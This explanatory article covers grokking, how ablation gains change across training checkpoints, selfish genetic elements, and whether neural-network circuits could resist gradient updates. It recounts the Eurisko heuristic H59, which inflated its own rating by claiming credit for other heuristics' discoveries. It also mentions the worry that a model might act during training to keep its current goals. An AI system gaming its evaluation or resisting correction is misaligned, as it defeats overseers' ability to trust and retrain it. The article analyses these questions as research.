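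The network soon got all the training sums right but still did badly on sums outside the training set. Its accuracy on those climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the final network uses. It treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the logit of each candidate answer $c$ is close to a weighted sum of the terms

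$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for five values of $k$, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are the network's key frequencies. At the right answer every cosine equals 1, so with equal weights the total is 5. At the number next to it, the five terms are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the total is about −2.

The logits can be written as a sum of waves of many frequencies, any of which can be deleted. Nanda and colleagues used this to track two measures through training. For the restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the waves that belong to the general method. For the excluded loss, they deleted only the five key frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so deleting five should barely raise the loss of a network that relies on memorisation.

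| Phase | Passes through the data | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The test loss minus the restricted loss is roughly the improvement gained by deleting everything except the general method. This gap appears during circuit formation, when the general method partly works but memorised content still worsens the answers to new sums. It closes during clean-up, when training removes that content. Deleting the frequencies that the general method does not use, shortly before clean-up, would therefore have improved the network, but so would further training.

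At the end of training, deleting everything but the key frequencies still cut the network's loss by 70%, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007, but the loss was already too small for this to matter. Nanda and colleagues also found an improvement in the four other training runs they analysed.

This resembles the "vestigial organs" that Nanda described in the AXRP interview. The memorised content was useful early on because it lowered the training loss before the network had learned the general method.

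Weight decay explains why training eventually removes the memorised answers. Suppose each point by which the right answer outscores its rivals adds 3 to the sum of squared weights if it comes from memorisation, but only 1 if it comes from the general method. Shifting one point from memorisation to the general method then lowers the sum of squared weights by 2 without changing the prediction on a training example. The shift doesn't reduce the training loss, but weight decay keeps driving it until no memorised content is left. In the real network, the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation and more steeply during clean-up.

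Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network didn't grok, and its excluded loss never rose. With less weight decay, grokking took longer, though one sentence in the appendix lists the times in the opposite order, probably by mistake. Dropout also led to grokking in some runs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same phases, using the same two loss measures, for other group operations, which are rules for combining two elements into a third.

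Longer training doesn't always favour the general method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as a competition between memorising and a general method, which differ in how efficiently they use the network's weights. Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the general method stays equally efficient. Experiments confirmed the resulting prediction of "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on a much smaller set of examples.

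It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Grokking needs scarce data. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised straight away, and so did a network trained on new five-digit addition problems at every step. Language models are trained on so much text that most of it appears only a few times. A long delay between memorising and generalising seems more likely for narrow skills with few, often repeated examples than for language as a whole.

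### Following a component through training

Grokking suggests a test for any component whose removal helps, which is to check whether the gain from ablating it shrinks across checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). If the gain shrinks steadily towards zero, more training would probably have brought the same improvement, but if it holds steady, that points to a lasting mismatch between the evaluation and the training objective. For example, the toy model of Chen and colleagues should keep its harmful-looking MLP layer however long it trains, because the filler token that the layer predicts comes next half the time.

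Dahiya and Blondin come closest to running this test on language models. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model should continue with the name that has appeared once. They replaced part of the model's internal state and measured how the right name's lead over the wrong one changed. They did this at an early checkpoint and again at the end of training.

| Model | What they replaced | Change in lead, early | Change in lead, end of training |
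|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first training run | Output of the first MLP layer | +1.12 | −4.08 |
| GPT-2, second training run | Output of the first MLP layer | +1.47 | −4.61 |
| Pythia-160M | Running sum at the wrong name's second mention | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| Pythia-12B | Running sum at the wrong name's second mention | +0.43 | −3.96 |
| OLMo-1B | Running sum at the wrong name's second mention | +0.04 | −5.14 |
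| Pythia-160M | Running sum at the wrong name's first mention | +2.15 | +2.08 |

Early in training, GPT-2 did better on this task when the output of its first MLP layer was replaced with the layer's output on a similar sentence without the repeated name. By the end of training, the model depended on the original output. Replacing the running sum at the second mention of the name shows the same reversal in Pythia and OLMo. In Pythia-160M, random numbers of the same overall size worked as well as values from another sentence, so the effect came from losing the original information.

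In the last row, by contrast, replacing the running sum at the wrong name's first mention with random numbers helped as much at the end of training as near the start. This makes sense because a model that can't read the wrong name properly is less likely to repeat it. Longer training would not remove this kind of gain, since the information hurts performance on these sentences but is useful in ordinary text.

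The gain from removing a component can shrink during training without the component itself changing. In Pythia, a head that lowers the wrong name's score develops after the copying heads, so the copying may do less damage later because that head corrects it. Dahiya and Blondin report gains from replacing the copying heads at the early checkpoints, but not how those gains changed afterwards. They measured the gains on one narrow task and didn't test whether replacing these heads would have lowered the loss on general text.

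Several studies have tracked how much removing attention heads harms performance over the course of training, which is the same measurement as the gain from removal, with the opposite sign. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed each of the 16 heads in a small transformer before, during and after a sudden improvement on its task. Before the improvement, no removal raised the loss by as much as 0.02. Afterwards, removing any head in the first layer raised it by 3.1 to 3.7.

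Heads can also become less important as training goes on. In a small language model, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) found that removing one head, which attends to the current token, was most damaging partway through training and less so later. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) zeroed two heads in Pythia-14M that help the model interpret ambiguous words. By the last checkpoints, zeroing one of them had nearly the same effect on that layer as zeroing both, so the other contributed little. Heads like these might be vestigial, but that doesn't mean they do harm, and none of these studies followed a head whose removal lowers the loss on ordinary text.

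Halawi and colleagues argued from a single finished model, Llama-2-7B, that the harmful late layers they found weren't caused by too little training. Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training would have tested this more directly.

If a researcher picks the attention head whose removal helps most at the final checkpoint, the choice will depend partly on luck, and the gain from removing that head will seem to have grown during training. Picking the head at an early checkpoint makes the gain seem to shrink. Using separate questions to choose the head and to measure its gain avoids both errors. Developers also usually reduce the step size towards the end of training, so a gain may stop shrinking only because the weights have almost stopped changing. Continuing the training at a larger step size would show whether the gain starts to shrink again.

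Grokking shows that extrapolating from a trend can mislead. The gain from deleting memorised content grew for thousands of passes before it collapsed. At pass 9,000, more training would have seemed likely to increase the gain further, but clean-up began 400 passes later.

The Pythia models suit this test because each has 154 published checkpoints. Researchers could search the final model for heads whose removal improves arithmetic, as Nguyen and colleagues did with SmolLM3, and then measure how removing each head affects performance on arithmetic and ordinary text at earlier checkpoints.

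## What would make a component selfish

To count as selfish, a component would have to lower performance and survive however long training continues. Like a selfish gene, it would also have to survive because of its own effects. "Selfish" implies no motive. A well-understood case in mice shows what such a gene needs, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't seem to provide it.

### A gene complex that disables its rivals

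In some house mice, about a third of chromosome 17 is a variant called the t haplotype, a set of genes that are usually inherited together. Mice have two copies of this chromosome, and each normally reaches about half of the offspring. But when a male has one t copy and one ordinary copy, 90% to 100% of his offspring inherit the t copy, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (2026). Females with one t copy pass it to about half of their offspring, as usual.

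The male makes equal numbers of sperm with and without the t haplotype, but several of the haplotype's genes make a poison, which is thought to disrupt a protein that controls the sperm's tail. These genes act early in sperm production, which may be why the poison affects both kinds of sperm. Another t gene makes an antidote, which stays inside the sperm that carry it. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* (2023) describes the remaining sperm as swimming vigorously but making no progress.

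This harms the mice, since two copies of the t kill or sterilise a mouse, depending on the variant. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that litters were 40% smaller when both parents carried one copy, with about four pups instead of seven. That is close to the loss expected if embryos with two copies die. If the father passes the t to 90% of embryos and the mother to 50%, 45% of embryos inherit two copies. Carrier males also father very few pups when their sperm compete with an ordinary male's, which *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice* suggests is because the antidote works only partly.

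The t can spread anyway. Suppose the population is stable, so an ordinary mouse leaves two surviving offspring on average, and carriers are so rare that they almost never mate with each other. If males pass the t to 90% of their offspring, a male carrier leaves 1.8 new carriers and a female leaves 1, for an average of 1.4. The table shows how many new carriers would come from 100 existing ones if carrying the t also reduced the number of surviving offspring.

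| Share of a male's offspring that inherit the t | No cost | 10% fewer offspring | 30% fewer offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (fair) | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 90% | 140 | 126 | 98 |

If the t were inherited fairly, any reduction in its carriers' fitness would make it decline. With 90% transmission, it spreads unless it reduces their fitness by more than about 29%. As it becomes common, carriers mate with each other more often and more embryos die, which keeps the share of carriers in wild populations between zero and about 30%.

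A selfish gene therefore needs a way into the next generation that doesn't depend on the success of the whole organism. The t also needs its poison and antidote genes to stay together, because a chromosome with only the poison would disable its own sperm. Chromosomes normally swap segments when sperm and eggs form, but stretches of the t run in reverse order, and *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* explains that these inversions block the swapping.

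According to *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice* (2022), the harm that selfish genes do favours genes elsewhere in the genome that block them, which in turn favours more effective selfish genes.

### Yeast that grow faster without a gene

Many organisms do better without a particular gene for a more ordinary reason. In *The Genomic Landscape and Evolutionary Resolution of Antagonistic Pleiotropy in Yeast*, Qian, Ma and colleagues (2012) studied 4,642 strains of baker's yeast, each lacking one gene that yeast can survive without. They grew all the strains together in six different media and used DNA labels to track which became more common. They compared these strains with 11 reference strains, each lacking a gene that was already defunct.

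In the standard rich medium, 32.6% of the deletions made the yeast significantly less fit and 5.1% made it fitter. Across the six media, the number of beneficial deletions ranged from 147 to 643. Many of these were harmful in other media. Deleting PDR17, a gene involved in transporting membrane molecules, helped yeast that fed on glycerol but hurt it in a rich medium with 6% alcohol. Deleting MIG1 helped in a medium that imitated oak sap but hurt in the standard rich medium.

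Of the 1,249 deletions that helped in at least one medium, 566 also did measurable harm in another. Qian and colleagues assume that the other 683 genes must be useful somewhere too, since yeast would otherwise have lost them. That is reasonable for most genes, but not when looking for selfish ones, which can persist without being useful. Better evidence comes from 64 yeast strains of diverse origins, which had lost the 1,249 genes less often than genes whose deletion made no difference in any medium. This suggests that many of the 1,249 are useful in conditions the experiment didn't test.

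Some of the gains didn't come from the missing gene. Qian and colleagues retested 24 of the fitter strains one at a time, and 22 were again fitter than normal yeast. But when they made new deletions of the same 24 genes, they confirmed the gain for only 11. The original strains had probably picked up other helpful mutations. After correcting for such errors, they estimated that about 630 genes, or 13.6%, are harmful in at least one of the six media.

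Fission yeast, a distant relative, shows a similar pattern. In *Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning* (2023), 265 of 3,509 gene deletions made colonies grow faster in a rich medium, but only 22 did in a minimal one. Deleting a gene that regulates the response to amino acid starvation sped up growth in the rich medium and slowed it in the minimal one.

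Evolution can reduce these trade-offs by lowering a gene's activity where it does harm. In 22 of the 25 cases that Qian and colleagues checked in strains adapted to two conditions, the gene was less active in the condition where it was harmful. Zhang (2023) suggests in *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* that such strains keep the genes intact because they also encounter conditions in which the genes help. Such a gene therefore persists because it helps the whole yeast cell succeed, with no special route of transmission.

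### A rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

Eurisko, a computer program from the early 1980s, is an example from outside biology. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote it to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. Its heuristics could create and modify other heuristics, as well as concepts in subjects such as mathematics and a space-battle game.

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that kept a record, with many labelled entries, for each concept or heuristic. One entry, Worth, held a rating of its usefulness from 0 to 1,000. Another named the person or heuristic that had created the record. George Johnson recounts that in the space-battle game, the creator entries all named Lenat at first, but more and more of them came to name heuristics.

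Some concepts had two ratings, one for the thing itself and one for how useful its record had been to Eurisko. The energy gun, a weapon in the game, had its first rating cut from 500 to 100 because ships that carried it kept losing simulated battles. Its second rating fell from 500 to 400 because Eurisko's attempts to draw analogies with other weapons had produced nothing useful. Other things being equal, the program also gave priority to running heuristics with higher Worth ratings.

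One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it and at first couldn't see why it scored so high. He then found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its Worth rose with the quality of discoveries it had not contributed to.

Like the t haplotype, H59 could succeed without helping the system it belonged to, because its rating depended on which heuristics were credited with discoveries, not on whether it helped make them. A useless heuristic with a near-perfect rating would presumably waste computing time, but Lenat doesn't describe measuring any loss, so it is less clear that H59 made Eurisko perform worse.

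The flaw was hard to fix because the heuristics could modify all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against this behaviour. Lenat eventually stopped them from modifying a small part of the program. Another heuristic was that all machine-created heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated, and Eurisko happened to choose that heuristic as one of the first to eliminate.

### What gradient descent passes on

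Gradient descent doesn't record which component made a discovery. Apart from any weight decay, it changes each weight according to that weight's own effect on the shared loss. The spread of the t haplotype depends on how many offspring a carrier leaves and what share of them inherit it. Nothing in a weight's update corresponds to that share. Training also doesn't copy components, so one attention head can't displace another by multiplying faster.

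Unlike a gene, which disappears unless organisms copy it in every generation, a weight keeps its value unless training changes it. A harmful component can therefore persist simply because training does not remove it. To count as selfish, the component would have to prevent its own removal by changing the gradients that its weights receive.

A component could be shielded from training if its output were zero on every training text, because its output weights would receive no gradient. But it would also do no harm on those texts, since it would have no effect on the loss. An attention head fixed on one token is another candidate, because training can barely redirect its attention. But its output weights still receive a gradient, so training can reduce the head's entire output.

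The remaining case is a component that is active and harmful, but whose weights are at a point where the gradients cancel. The convexity result rules this out for components that act only on the logits. It is still possible for components that act through later layers, as in the constructed example where a later neuron corrects a head's error only while the head is near full strength.

Reinforcement learning offers another possibility, because the model learns from answers that it produced itself. Suppose a question has a good answer with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0, and the model gives the good answer with probability $p$. If $z$ is the good answer's lead in logits, the average reward rises with $z$ at the rate

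$$p(1-p).$$

When a component has pushed $p$ down to 0.001, this rate is also about 0.001. The model produces the good answer once in 1,000 attempts, so training rarely reinforces it. In ordinary text prediction, if the good answer is the next token, the loss falls with $z$ at the rate $1-p$, or 0.999. Text prediction therefore corrects a confident mistake about a thousand times as strongly.

A component that suppresses good answers could slow its own correction during reinforcement learning. It would then affect its own persistence, as selfishness requires. But the gradient still points towards the good answer, so this only delays the correction, and developers can shorten the delay by making the model try more varied answers.

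### Could a circuit resist being rewritten?

Some people who think about AI safety have suggested that certain circuits might resist updates, much as selfish genes escape the control of the rest of the genome. They distinguish this from the more familiar worry that a whole model might understand it is in training and act to keep its current goals. A resistant circuit could survive training without understanding anything.

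The suggestion is that this might happen if training sends no gradients to the circuit, or if other parts of the network have come to depend on it, so that disturbing it would raise the loss.

If developers freeze a layer, none of its components receive updates, whether helpful or harmful, so no component there persists because of its own effects. Dependence between components can make a harmful one persist because of its own effects. In the constructed example, the head's error leads training to develop the neuron that corrects it, and weakening the head slightly then increases the loss. The head's harm therefore helps to preserve it. This is about as close to a selfish gene as ordinary gradient descent seems likely to come, though the head doesn't spread, and training may find a way to remove it that avoids the increase in loss.

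The further suggestion that such circuits might develop ever more elaborate defences is much harder to believe. If training produces many slightly harmful circuits and removes the ones that are easy to change, those that remain will be hard to change, but this only selects among existing circuits. For defences to build on one another, training would have to favour circuits for being resistant, and gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss.

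Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, which tends to break up harmful combinations, but it is disputed whether training has anything similar. The original suggestion was that it has no direct equivalent. One reply proposes dropout. If dropout disables each component independently 10% of the time, and a harmful head depends on one later neuron for protection, the head is active without that neuron in 9% of training steps. In those steps, the gradient weakens the head. The reply acknowledges that dropout could also favour backup copies of the protective neuron.

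The same reply cites Eurisko as a case of the phenomenon but reports no known case in a neural network. It describes hypothetical circuits that copy themselves backwards through the layers, which would supply the missing route of transmission. Ordinary training has no known mechanism for this.

According to a separate argument from 2026, when replicators join to form a larger individual, a little conflict among them should remain because natural selection can't suppress conflicts whose effects are too small. In a population of size $N$, chance outweighs differences in reproductive success that are much smaller than $1/N$. Qian and colleagues put the relevant population size for yeast at about 10 million, so selection can act on a difference of around one in 10 million, although their experiment could only detect differences down to about one in 100. A gene that benefits at the organism's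 expense can persist if the harm is too small for selection to act on.

Half of this reasoning extends fairly easily to circuits in neural networks. Random batches make gradients noisy, so training may leave some slightly harmful components in place. But in biology, a gene below the limit gains by multiplying inside the organism or at the expense of its partners. A circuit has no such gain, so noise might allow a harmful circuit to stay but doesn't favour it for doing harm.

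### Conflict in a system with one purpose

Components can also work against each other without any of them being harmful. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, asked why animals and people seem to have conflicting impulses, when a brain without such conflict would appear to serve them better. They proved that the best possible decision-making system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict if its resources are limited. This can happen even when natural selection acts only on the success of the whole.

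Their model is a simplified kind of circuit with a limit on its computational complexity. They defined conflict using game theory and developed a method for inferring it from the system (Livnat 2006, *Computer Science/Discrete Mathematics Seminar I*, the abstract of a talk on this work). They showed that the best circuit within the limit can consist of conflicting agents. They did not show that it must, and the result applies only to a restricted class of circuits.

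An example simpler than the paper's model roughly illustrates the result. An animal must decide whether to approach some food. The food's value is 1 or 3 and the harm from danger is 0 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely. One part of the animal's brain senses only the food and pushes the animal forward with strength equal to the food's value. Another part senses only the danger and pushes the animal back with strength equal to the harm. The animal approaches if the forward push is stronger.

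| | Both parts | Danger part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of food eaten | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Average value after subtracting danger | 1.25 | 1.00 |

With both parts, the animal makes the best decision in every situation. The food part still behaves exactly as it would if only food mattered, and by that standard the danger part is harmful. Removing the danger part makes the animal eat more but leaves it worse off.

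Livnat and Pippenger's agents are therefore selfish in a different sense from the t haplotype. If a circuit is the best one within a complexity limit, removing an agent can't improve it as long as the simpler circuit that remains is also within the limit. Finding two components that push in opposite directions is not evidence that the network would do better without one of them.

### Four tests for a selfish component

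To show that a component is selfish, researchers would have to establish that removing it lowers the training loss itself, that the gain lasts through further training, and that the component persists because of its own effects rather than a trade-off between tasks.

The training loss is the easiest to check. Researchers should measure it under both zero and mean ablation, using training text that they didn't use to choose the component and keeping each kind of text in its original proportion. If the model was trained in several stages, they should measure each stage's objective.

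Whether the gain lasts takes more work. Besides tracking the gain across later checkpoints, researchers need to know how quickly training normally removes this much harm. They could find out by planting harmful components on purpose. Suppose the suspect raises the loss by 0.01. They could add several randomly generated heads to copies of the model, scale each so that it also raises the loss by 0.01, and continue training with the same step size. If the planted heads stop doing harm within 1,000 steps and the suspect is still harmful after 20,000, something is probably protecting it. (The t haplotype has lasted for an estimated 1.5 to 2 million years in mouse populations.)

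The hardest part is showing that the component causes its own persistence. Geneticists showed this for the t haplotype by breeding mice with incomplete versions of it. They found that a chromosome gains its advantage only if it carries the antidote gene and the poison genes are also present. The equivalent test for a network would be to disable the suspected protection and see whether training then removes the component.

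Researchers could first measure the slope of the training loss with respect to the component's strength, once normally and once with later components held at their usual outputs. If the slope is zero normally but 0.05 when the later components can't respond, their response contributes −0.05, which cancels the pressure to shrink the component. Many useful components might show the same pattern, so researchers would also need to continue training with that response blocked. As a control, they could block the responses of other later components instead. If the component shrinks only when they block the response that seems to protect it, the case for self-protection becomes much stronger.

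Removing a component can lower the average loss on a sample of texts but raise the true average, because a sample can miss rare tasks. Suppose a component raises the loss by 0.001 on nearly all texts and lowers it by 5 on one text in 2,000. It lowers the average loss by about 0.0015, so it is useful. Yet a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 61% chance of containing none of the texts on which it helps, and in such a sample removing it would look like a pure gain. Researchers should therefore run the model with and without the component on as much of the training data as possible, and examine the texts on which removal raises the loss most. If those texts have something in common, such as a rare language or an unusual kind of sum, researchers should collect many more of the same kind and recalculate the average with each kind weighted by its true share of the training data.
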